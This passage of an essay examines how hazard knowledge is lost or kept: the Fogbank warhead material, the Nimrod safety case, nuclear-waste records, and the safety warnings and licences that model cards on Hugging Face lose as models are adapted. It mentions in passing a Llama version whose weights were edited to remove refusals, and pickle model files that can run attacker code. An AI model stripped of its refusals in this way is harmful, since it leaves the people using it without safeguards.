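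These figures don't measure what successors could understand. The only evidence on that comes from interviews, which give no rates. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies. One developer found that a transfer within the company could be as bad as a resignation, because a team that had moved to another project became too busy to answer questions. Another described having to reverse-engineer software while searching for something that was "probably written somewhere before".

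The interviews in *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) are more relevant to hazard notes because they cover knowledge of past failures at a national space research centre. Six of the ten participants said this knowledge disappeared as people came and went. Some of it was in a wiki, but one participant said the search was so poor that you usually couldn't find a page unless someone gave you the link. Another had used colleagues' notes on earlier problems and said they had saved a lot of time.

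## Cases where organisations lost or preserved knowledge of a hazard

Investigators have reconstructed in detail what happened when people needed missing knowledge about a nuclear-weapon material called Fogbank and about a British military aircraft. Counts of dead links and abandoned files don't show these consequences. The nuclear-waste industry faces a harder problem, because its hazard will outlast any organisation that could explain it. The industry has spent years planning how to inform people after those organisations are gone.

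### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, started a programme to keep the W76 in service for decades longer and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had by then retired or left.

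NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks and planned three precautions. It would build the new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and develop a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late. The pilot plant lost its funding for a time to more urgent programmes. NNSA dropped the substitute almost at once, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident of doing so again. (GAO pointed out that NNSA's own report on an earlier warhead programme warns against assuming that an old success will be easy to repeat.)

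Problems with the final batches of Fogbank were discovered in March 2007. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, split roughly equally between fixing Fogbank, reviving the substitute and keeping an assembly plant on standby.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and run it in a modern plant, and the result was too pure. The original purification step had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity. Once the new team understood this, they worked out how much of it the material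 needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the level.

Fogbank is a popular example of lost tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and have never written down. An organisation can recover some of this knowledge by asking. Janette Meacham, who leads knowledge management for a nuclear energy programme at Sandia National Laboratories, told Sandia Lab News (2021) that reports don't capture what happens when someone takes a difficult problem to an experienced colleague, who remembers something similar from 15 years ago and what to watch out for. Her team ran focus groups, a workshop and four-hour "deep dives", recorded interviews with retiring employees, and began tagging the results so that new staff could find them.

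Interviewing Fogbank's original makers would have helped, but it probably wouldn't have revealed the impurity's role, because they didn't know about it. They had, however, noted production failures like the ones the new team ran into. Records of failed batches are worth keeping even when nobody can explain the failures.

The dosage note could have a gap of the same kind. Suppose line 4 of the system prompt prevents unsafe answers only because line 9 tells the model to keep its answers short. The team never ran the test without line 9, so the note doesn't mention it. A later maintainer could leave line 4 unchanged, delete line 9 and bring the hazard back. Writing the note more carefully would not have prevented this. But if the company has stored the whole prompt and the original test, the maintainer can rerun the test, find that the safeguard has failed, and restore the deleted lines one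 at a time until it works again.

In an August 2009 statement, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints, NNSA denied the popular claim that it had forgotten the recipe. It blamed the normal difficulty of starting up a complex process from scratch and conceded that retirements had made this harder. NNSA had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account is easier to reconcile with the others than it sounds, because the engineers did have a recipe, though it had never included the crucial detail.

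GAO also blamed most of the delay on NNSA's failure to carry out its own precautions, and noted that the new plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Two full years of practice might have exposed the purity problem in time. Fogbank is good evidence that people can follow the surviving records and still get the wrong result. It is much weaker evidence of how much the missing records mattered, since nobody can separate their effect from that of opening the plant late.

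### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's designers had created this danger decades earlier. The year before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had completed the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

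The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the ministry's own Nimrod team the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care would have revealed the fire risk and saved the aircraft. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he found that the work was undermined by a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

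*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The people in charge signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

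This safety case was wrong from the beginning rather than becoming outdated, so it shows why documentation shouldn't be judged by whether it exists and has all its sections. Haddon-Cave criticised auditors because they checked that people had followed the process but tended not to ask whether the conclusions were right. Counting the model cards that have a limitations section is open to the same criticism, because the count can reveal missing warnings but not wrong or empty ones.

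He also found that safety cases for old military aircraft described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored their age. The hospital group that copied the original card onto its fine-tuned model made a similar mistake.

Haddon-Cave blamed the loss of the Nimrod on seven factors, one of which was organisational change. The ministry went through a major reorganisation and funding cuts between 2000 and 2005, almost exactly when the safety case was being prepared, and he calls these changes "distractions". The RAF was also flying the Nimrod more and kept postponing its retirement, so an ageing aircraft needed more attention just when managers had less to give. Fuel had been leaking in Nimrods since the 1970s, and people had grown used to it. The departure of experts who held undocumented knowledge is not the main subject of his account.

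He proposed making safety cases shorter and giving them to the people who run the equipment. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety, and to write them in-house, with front-line crews and maintainers playing a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case for its whole life and a single register of risks. He had seen documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and that consultants had padded to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor". Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash, whose first reports appeared in 2001.

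Haddon-Cave also endorsed a point made by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case years after it should have been written, and preferred to identify the hazards of the system as it now operates. This is good advice for a company that inherits a model with a nearly empty card, because its engineers will usually learn more from testing the model than from working out what the original developers believed.

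This conflicts somewhat with the advice in OAIS to keep whatever explanation an archive can gather. A full package for every hazard note could easily become what Haddon-Cave complained about, a shelf of documents that nobody opens. Planners of nuclear waste records had the same worry, so they separated the short document from the long ones.

### Records for nuclear waste

Some radioactive waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Several countries plan to bury it in deep repositories, and engineers design these to stay safe without anyone looking after them. The governments still want people to know what is down there. From March 2011 to April 2018 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, ran an initiative on how to achieve this, with experts from 14 countries. Its final report, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and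 Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), describes 35 mechanisms under nine approaches:

| Approach | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Dedicated record sets and summary files | Key Information File; Set of Essential Records |
| Memory institutions | Archives; libraries; museums |
| Markers | Surface markers; monuments; sub-surface markers; deep geological markers; surface traces |
| Time capsules | Large visible capsules; large invisible capsules; small capsules |
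| Culture, education and art | Industrial heritage; reuse of the site; heritage inventories; local history societies; traditions and other intangible heritage; education, research and training; public information; art |
| Knowledge management | Knowledge retention tools; knowledge risk analysis; a philosophy of sharing knowledge |
| Oversight provisions | Monitoring; land-use control; clear and planned responsibilities |
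| International mechanisms | Regulations and agreements; standards and guidelines; inventories and catalogues; co-operation; education and training; archiving initiatives |
| Regulatory framework | National regulation; safeguards |

The initiative itself developed the two mechanisms in the first row. The Key Information File is a single short document about one repository, for educated readers without specialist knowledge. The idea arose because national programmes will produce far more records than a newcomer could get through. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019), it should contain enough for such readers to recognise and understand the hazard. Every country would use the same format, with sections on:

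- why the repository exists and where it is
- the design of the containers and the facility
- the waste inside
- the safety case
- the disposal records
- similar repositories elsewhere in the world

The agency wants the file to be public, widely distributed and available in several languages. The last section is useful because someone who finds one country's file in a few thousand years will learn from it that there are other hazardous sites. Experts have drafted examples for sites in New Mexico, Sweden and France.

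The Set of Essential Records is for people who need more detail than the Key Information File provides. Staff select it from the full archive during the repository's working life, and it should contain enough for present and future readers to understand the repository and how it performs. An engineer investigating a leak would want these records, while someone deciding whether to drill nearby might need only the Key Information File.

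The dosage note could use the same division. The package with the test questions, answers and dose limits would be the essential records. The short file might read like this (again, the details are invented):

> When asked in Portuguese how much of a medicine to take, this model gave an unsafe dose in 22 of 50 tests. It gave no unsafe doses when its instructions included the sentence "For any question about doses, refer the user to a pharmacist." We tested only the original model. If you have changed the model or its instructions, it needs to be tested again. The questions and grading rules are in the dosage test package, which the company and the national library both keep.

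This is only a little longer than the original note, and it would fit in the description field of a GGUF file. The developer in Lisbon could act on it without finding the test package.

The agency believes no single mechanism will work over every timescale, so a country should combine several that differ in timescale, medium, content, method of transmission, the people responsible and location. Otherwise one event could make them all fail. A fire that destroys an archive, for example, does not harm a stone marker. Ten copies of a hazard note on Hugging Face provide less protection than they appear to, because a change in the site's rules could affect all ten.

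The mechanisms should also refer to one another. Otherwise, even if a country had 35 of them, a reader could find only the least informative one. A marker has room for very little text, so its main use may be to tell people that fuller records exist and where to look. Cross-references also let readers check a suspicious message against an independent one.

The initiative also changed the purpose of the records. Earlier planners had mostly tried to frighten people away, as in the well-known "Landscape of Thorns" proposal to cover a site with enormous spikes. The Nuclear Energy Agency still regards keeping intruders out as a valid aim, but concluded that keeping people informed and alert would do this better than frightening them. Future people might also have good reasons to open a repository and retrieve the waste, and a threat would not help them decide whether to do so or how to do it safely.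 Members of the initiative also worried that markers might attract visitors, which seems plausible for something as unusual as a field of giant spikes.

The same reasoning applies to a system prompt. Suppose a developer writes "DO NOT DELETE" beside line 4 and gives no reason. The next maintainer may keep the line for years after it stops being necessary, or may decide that the warning is out of date and delete the line. If the developer had recorded the reason and the test, the maintainer could replace line 4 with a better instruction and check that it works.

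Since the initiative ended, the agency has continued this work through an expert group on awareness preservation. Awareness here means continuing to know that a repository exists, which is more basic than understanding the records. Model hubs already have this problem. Someone who downloads a quantised copy and has never heard of the dosage fault has no reason to search for the company's note about it, however well preserved the note is.

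The nuclear-waste programme shows how a large group of specialists would design such records with enough time and money. No one will know for centuries whether the design works.

### Stand-alone records or continuous care

The Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes two ways to pass information to the future. In mediated transmission, each generation reviews the records, checks that people can still read and understand them, and passes them on. In non-mediated transmission, the original message goes directly to its eventual reader, as with a buried time capsule. The agency recommends using both, but an organisation with a limited budget has to decide which to put first, and people who think about preservation disagree about which that should be.

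The best argument for records that stand alone is that stewards become unavailable. They retire, as the Fogbank engineers did, lose their funding, or get taken up with a reorganisation. A record that needs a knowledgeable person to explain it is useful only while that person is in the job. The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, because a steward can't brief someone who downloaded a file anonymously. Intermediaries can also introduce errors or soften a warning that embarrasses them, and a sealed original avoids both.

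Those who favour continuous care can reply that a sealed record is only as good as its writers' guesses about the future. Nobody in the 1980s could have written down the impurity that Fogbank depended on. If the production line had never closed, its staff would not have needed the explanation, and they would at least have seen that something was wrong as soon as they changed the purification. Nimrod also supports the case for continuous care. It had an expensive document that hardly anyone at Kinloss knew about, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case needs "constant maintenance". With AI models, the hazard itself may also change each time somebody fine-tunes the weights. The writer of a sealed note can tell readers to test again, but someone must still be at work to do the testing and correct the note.

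Much of this disagreement depends on whether a responsible person will still be there when someone reads the documentation. A company that still runs the model can keep such a person and should pay for one, because someone who looks after the documentation continuously also catches mistakes nobody foresaw. Once the weights are public, the developer should assume that most readers will have nobody to ask. In either case, it makes sense to write the stand-alone record first, since it costs less and the responsible person will need it too.

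A repository's rock and engineered barriers should keep the waste in place even if everyone forgets about it, so the records are a backup. Most AI safeguards lack this advantage. For the dosage model, the barrier is line 4 of the prompt, which lasts only as long as everyone who edits the prompt decides to keep it. The closest equivalent to a sealed repository would be to train the fault out of the model, although later fine-tuning might bring it back.

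### Departures at AI developers

AI companies have lost safety staff and closed safety teams. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The remaining members moved to other groups, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, became head of the company's alignment work but left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, after the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. That team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI.

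So responsibility for part of OpenAI's safety research changed hands at least twice in four months. This doesn't show that the company lost any knowledge of a hazard. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, which is a dispute about priorities. The people who took over may have had everything they needed, but very little is publicly known about what happened to the team's test results and notes, or whether the new people could interpret them.

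Public evidence on the question is thin, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an AI developer misjudging a hazard because the person who understood it had gone. This may be partly because nobody has had the access to look for one. GAO's auditors read NNSA's project plans, interviewed officials at three weapons laboratories and toured the factories, and Haddon-Cave's team examined 30 years of an aircraft's history. A missing explanation for a line in a system prompt would rarely lead to an inquiry on that scale. The maintainer would delete the line, some users would get bad answers, and quite possibly no one would connect the two.

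Even thorough investigations can't establish how often such losses happen, because investigators choose cases that went badly. GAO concentrated on Fogbank and one other problem because they were among the most significant technical challenges in refurbishing the weapons. If NNSA remade a dozen other parts from old drawings without trouble, the auditors had no reason to mention it. A safety case that prevents an accident, by leading an engineer to move a fuel pipe for example, leaves investigators nothing to examine. The example of the engineer at the space research centre who saved a lot of time with colleagues' notes was recorded only because an interviewer asked about it.

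## What happens to model cards when models on Hugging Face are adapted

Anyone can download the model cards on Hugging Face, unlike the material departing staff left behind at OpenAI, which outsiders can't see. Several research groups have downloaded the cards on a large scale. Most counted what the cards contain, and one also compared the cards of derivative models with those of their parents.

### Shorter cards

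Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million models. About 67% had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. They also compared adapted models with the parent models named in their metadata, using only pairs in which both models had a card. On average, the adapted model's card was about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half as long as its parent's.

Software generated at least part of many of these cards. About 30% of derivatives had a card with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, probably because the software used to make those fills in part of the card, as it did for *test_trainer*.

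The researchers also compared wording by measuring how many terms two texts share. The cards of two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent's card. This suggests that the cards tend to change in the same way, probably because their makers use the same templates. If each uploader had dropped or changed text at random, the two cards would have been less like each other than like the parent's.

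The 5,000-character difference between parent and child cards is an average over pairs, so a parent with thousands of children counts thousands of times. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) found 5,240 models in July 2024 that named the same small language model, DistilBERT, as their base. Much of the comparison is therefore between the cards of a few famous models and those of everyone else. If the parent's card is twice as long as the child's and the difference is 5,000 characters, the child's card also has about 5,000. That is more than the site's average of 3,576, so derivatives' cards are short only compared with their parents' cards. Cards also can't keep shrinking by 5,000 characters with each generation, because most are shorter than that to begin with.

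Nearly every model in a family tree had a card, while missing cards were far more common among models with no known relatives. This pattern is partly circular, because uploaders normally name a model's parent in the card's metadata. A derivative without a card usually can't be placed in a family tree, so the comparison leaves out the derivatives most detached from their documentation.

Length is also a poor guide to content. A long card may be mostly benchmark tables, which a child model's card can drop without much harm, whereas the whole dosage note is about 200 characters. Somebody has to read the cards to find out whether the warnings are still there.

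### How many derivatives document safety

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used an AI model to do this reading. They wanted fine-tuned models for safety tests and began with a census of those available. In January 2026 they picked four popular base models with one to two billion parameters, made by Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. They then collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters tagged as based on one of the four.

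A keyword filter kept the 1,298 of these whose cards contained terms related to training or safety, such as "lora" (a kind of adapter) or "refusal". The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered four yes-or-no questions about each remaining card: whether it explicitly documented the task the model was fine-tuned for, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. The researchers repeated the process for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion.

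| | Four small models | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives collected | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Cards kept by the keyword filter | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Task documented | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Method documented | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Dataset documented | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Safety intent or measures documented | 147 | 324 | 12 |

Only 5% of the small models' derivatives had a card that the judge counted as documenting safety, while 39% had one that documented the method. For the 8B model the figures were 10% and 62%, and for the 27B model 9% and 80%. The larger models' derivatives had higher safety figures mainly because more of their cards passed the filter. Among the cards that the judge read, the share with safety information was 11% for the small models, 14% for the 8B model and 11% for the 27B model. Many uploaders, or their software, evidently documented how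 they trained the model but not its safety.

The results also varied with the base model. The judge found safety information for 36 of the 324 derivatives of Google's small model (11%), but for only 10 of the 549 derivatives of DeepSeek's (2%).

These counts could be too low, because the judge never saw the 1,390 small derivatives that the filter removed. Some of them presumably had almost empty cards, but an uploader can describe a hazard without using the expected vocabulary. The dosage note, for example, contains none of the three safety keywords that Han and Takahashi give as examples: "alignment", "safety" and "refusal".

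The counts could also be too high. If the judge wrongly answered "yes" for one in twenty of the roughly 1,200 cards that had no safety information, about 60 of the 147 would be false positives. The same error rate would barely affect the figure for training methods, because most of the cards did document the method.

The safety question is broad, too. Han and Takahashi's list of the 24 models they chose to study has a column for safety notes on each card, separate from the AI judge's answers. One entry, a version of Llama whose maker edited the weights to stop it refusing harmful requests, gets a "Yes" with the explanation "Refusal removal". The official release of Qwen3-1.7B gets a "No", as do two models that the same uploader fine-tuned on a dataset called "sft-harm-data".

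It is reasonable to count an announcement that somebody has removed a model's refusals, because it accurately states a hazard that anyone choosing a model for a health app would want to know about. But this means some of the 147 cards may belong to models that their makers deliberately made less safe. Qwen's official card is also marked "No", so people who fine-tuned that model had no safety note to pass on, and some of the documentation that appears to have been lost never existed.

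### Keyword counts in popular models' cards

The most popular models appear to be much better documented. Of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% had a card, 85.0% stated a licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses.

The 75.2% figure needs a closer look because it seems to come from a keyword search. Chae and colleagues took twelve categories of risk from a US government framework, gave each a list of words, and counted a model towards a category if its documentation contained at least one word from the list. The highest counts were for information security (288 models) and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256). Only these two categories have lists that include "capabilities", a word developers often use when they advertise a model.

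Suppose a card consisted of one sentence: "This model has strong coding capabilities and runs in any Python environment." It would count towards both of those categories, and "environment" would add a third, environmental impacts. The dosage note would count towards none, unless the search also matched parts of words and found "harm" in "pharmacist".

The search is more informative about cards with no matches. If the 75.2% does come from these lists, the documentation for 124 of the 500 most popular models contains none of the listed words, even though some of those words are common.

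Within this group, a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of the keywords its card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many keywords, while cards from Qwen, whose models made up 19% of the sample, contained few.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Among 66,909 models, the median card was 451 words long for the most-downloaded tenth and 234 for the bottom 80%. They class the difference as small. If you picked one model at random from each group, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time.

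Both results can be right. Wu and colleagues compared popular models with obscure ones, whereas the other study covered only popular models. The two studies also measured different things. Wu and colleagues found more code examples and links to papers in the cards of popular models, but none of the 31 features they examined concerned safety or limitations, so popular models may well have better instructions without having better warnings.

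Researchers noticed the gap before most of the models in Han and Takahashi's census existed. In a 2024 study, Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards and, according to Chae and colleagues, found notable weaknesses in how the cards described limitations and evaluation.

### Terms of use

A licence can also serve as rough safety documentation, since some licences list uses the developer forbids. The best-known of these are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. The one for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, restricts certain medical and legal uses. Readers can learn from such a clause which uses worried the developer, but not what goes wrong.

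RAIL licences seem to have become less common. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found them on 24.0% of the 174,163 model repositories that had a licence in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) put their share at 12.1%. The two studies may have calculated these shares from different totals, so the real fall could be smaller.

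Licence terms also change when people adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them. Most of the changes were away from RAIL and the companies' own licences for Llama and Google's Gemma. The new licence was often a permissive one such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. In other cases it was a copyleft licence, which requires people who share modified versions to keep the same terms.

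Gemma's licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When uploaders replaced this licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these provisions. They may have had no right to do this, and Google's restrictions may still apply, but anyone who reads the derivative's licence won't find them there.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licence terms one step further, into software that uses the models. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models and analysed the code to confirm that it ran them. AI-specific licences usually restrict how a model can be used. Only 0.4% of the links from models with such a licence led to software that also had one. Nearly all the rest led to software under permissive terms.

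By the study's rules, 35.5% of all links between a model and a piece of software involved a licence conflict. The rate was only 3.2% under a compatibility table from the European Commission, which doesn't cover the special clauses in AI licences. Developers could resolve an estimated 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their software.

The 0.4% is easy to misread because a project's licence mainly covers the project's own code. Many of these projects probably don't contain the model, only a line of code that downloads it, so their developers can publish that code under MIT without claiming to change the model's terms. However, Jewitt and colleagues point out that AI licences commonly require the software to include the original terms. Lawyers would have to determine whether that applies to a project that only downloads the model. The practical safety problem is that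 someone who installs the software and checks its licence won't learn that the model's developer had forbidden, say, medical use.

Many models have no licence to check. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 37.8% of 760,460 models declared one in the standard metadata. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that, among popular models, those with no documented licence accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. The share of downloads under licences with a use policy fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025.

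### Is a link to the parent's card enough?

There is a reasonable case for keeping an adapted model's card short, because the original developer can correct the parent's card in one place. The hospital group in the earlier example copied the whole card and ended up with a stale dosage note. It could instead have named the parent model, described its own changes and referred readers to the parent's card for everything else. On this view, most of the missing 5,000 characters did not need repeating.

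Readers of an adapted model's card can rely on a link to the parent model for safety warnings only if the link leads to the right model, the parent's card contains the warnings and keeps them, and the warnings are true of the adapted model.

The links themselves are in fairly good condition. Of the roughly 127,000 parent links in their data, Stalnaker and colleagues couldn't match 2,501, about 2%, with any known model. Some of the missing models may have been deleted or made private, and other names may have been mistyped. Another 596 models had been renamed. Hugging Face redirects old names to the new ones, but the researchers couldn't tell for how long. In 16,477 cases the uploader had left out the owner's name, which can make the reference ambiguous. "Roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name.

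The median lineage in Stalnaker and colleagues' data had four models, so someone using the last one would have to follow three links to read all its ancestors' cards. If each link works 98% of the time, all three work about 94% of the time. That would be acceptable, but only 15.4% of the models declared a parent.

A link on a web page doesn't help people who never open the page. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for instance by quantising them, accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Some people who use these repackaged models may get the file through an app and see neither the repackager's card nor the original.

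The parent model's card can also be inadequate. One of OpenAI's image models had 5.8 million downloads, but its card contained almost nothing beyond basic technical settings, so a link to it is no better than no link. For two of Microsoft's models, Hugging Face's own staff wrote the card because the developers hadn't.

Developers may later rewrite or delete a good card, though there seems to be no published count of how often they do this to the cards of models that others have built on. Even a conscientious developer can remove a warning that others still need. For example, the company behind the dosage model might fix the fault, upload new weights to the same repository and remove the warning. Its card would then be correct, but the hospital group's model would still be based on the old weights, and the group's link would lead to a page that no longer mentions Portuguese. The group could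 avoid this by linking to the exact version of the card it had read.

Whether the parent card's warnings still hold for a derivative depends on how its maker changed the model. They should hold for an identical copy, and a quick check may be enough for a quantised version. They may not hold after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi tested fine-tunes and found some safer than the base model and others less safe. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card template that treats every safety claim as applying only to one specific release. The maker of a derivative could refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word, and would be asked to mark which sections remain valid.

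That doesn't take many words. The hospital group's entire safety section could look like this (the details are invented):

> This model was fine-tuned from version 2.1 of the dosage model. We read the parent's card as it stood on 3 March. It lists one hazard, unsafe doses in Portuguese, and describes line 4 of the system prompt as preventing it. We repeated the test with line 4 in place and got 15 unsafe answers out of 50, so line 4 is not a reliable safeguard. We have not tested other languages.

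This card is much shorter than a typical parent's card, and more useful to the hospital's staff than a complete copy would be. So the defence of short cards is correct about length, but cards like the hospital group's are probably rare. Repeating the parent's safety test would surely count as a safety measure, but the judge found safety intent or measures in only 147 of the 2,688 small derivatives.

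## Whether warnings issued after release reach existing copies

Even a careful model card can only warn about hazards its writers knew of. If the company behind the dosage model had discovered the Portuguese fault a year after release, it could have corrected its card in minutes. But by then the hospital group would have had its fine-tuned version, the developer in Lisbon would have had a quantised file on a server, and other people's software would have been downloading the model by name without anyone opening its page. Few of these users would have had a reason to read the card again.

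### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how widely developers use models that already have a public warning. They studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database as of January 2026. The warnings concern security defects rather than bad answers. A typical warning is about pickle, a Python file format that can contain commands as well as numbers, so loading a model may run an attacker's code. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names, and Hugging Face for derivatives of the models and apps that use them.

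| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Some of this is harmless. The flagged model with the most references, 976, is one that Hugging Face made for automated testing.

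Apart from test models, the most widely used was a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, uploaded by the user lxyuan. It has over 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a workflow-automation tool whose Hugging Face plugin names the classifier. The project publishes ready-to-run packages built from that code, and someone who installs one may not know about the model or the warning.

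People have also fine-tuned the classifier into 24 other models. Four of these use safetensors, a format that holds no executable code, and the other 20 kept the older format. Scanners had not checked most of the 24, though several triggered warnings of their own. These warnings don't prove that anything dangerous spread from the classifier, because fine-tuning software normally writes a new file instead of editing the old one.

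The researchers also studied how developers load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They traced how the model's name moved through each program and looked for recurring paths. Developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or made loading depend on a practical condition, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring paths included a check of the file's origin or integrity. In 533 places, the code loaded a model with a pickle-type fault in a way that could trigger it. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard built into the loading function.

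The finding that nobody checked is less certain than it sounds, because the search returned only the 50 most frequent paths for each programming framework and could have missed a precaution that few developers take. The researchers also discarded nearly all text in the code except the models' names before searching. Developers use a short piece of text to pin a model to an exact revision so that they always get the same file, so the analysis probably couldn't distinguish those who did this from those who didn't.

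The study is also better evidence that projects are exposed to flagged models than that developers ignored warnings. It counts references at one point in time, and a program may name a model in its code without ever loading it. The count doesn't show whether developers saw the flag, or whether it existed when they chose the model. The paper's bibliography dates the sentiment classifier to 2023 and Protect AI's page about it to 2024, so some projects may have adopted the classifier before the warning existed. The count also leaves out developers who saw a warning and removed the model.

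There is also no comparison group. The warnings probably had little effect if 22% of similar unflagged models also appear in public code, but they may have worked rather well if the figure is 60%. Because Protect AI's labels come from automated scans, a developer who investigated a flag and found a false alarm would look the same in the data as one who never noticed it.

### Withdrawn datasets

Withdrawn datasets give better evidence on timing, because each withdrawal has a date. In April 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC's creators took down their videos of people filmed by several cameras. Outside investigators had criticised how both groups collected the images.

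In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) read a fifth of the papers that cited each of two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, or their derivatives. The sampled papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times, counting derivatives. That suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses in all, although some of the work probably began before the datasets were withdrawn.

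Most of this use was through derivatives. The researchers found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two datasets containing its images were still available. They found the original MS-Celeb-1M on two other sites, along with five derived datasets and 20 GitHub repositories of models trained on it.

The withdrawals also removed documentation. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M, which allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, disappeared with the Microsoft website that hosted it. Neither dataset's page told people to stop using the data. Instead, Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student paper. A developer who responds to a newly found hazard by deleting the model's repository similarly risks leaving copies in use while removing the page that could have told their users what was wrong.

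Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut back, and found that only one team, behind a collection called Tiny Images, had publicly asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. They propose that creators publish a deprecation report containing:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and the risks
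- a plan for carrying it out, including which derivatives it affects
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for later access, for example by auditors
- a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data

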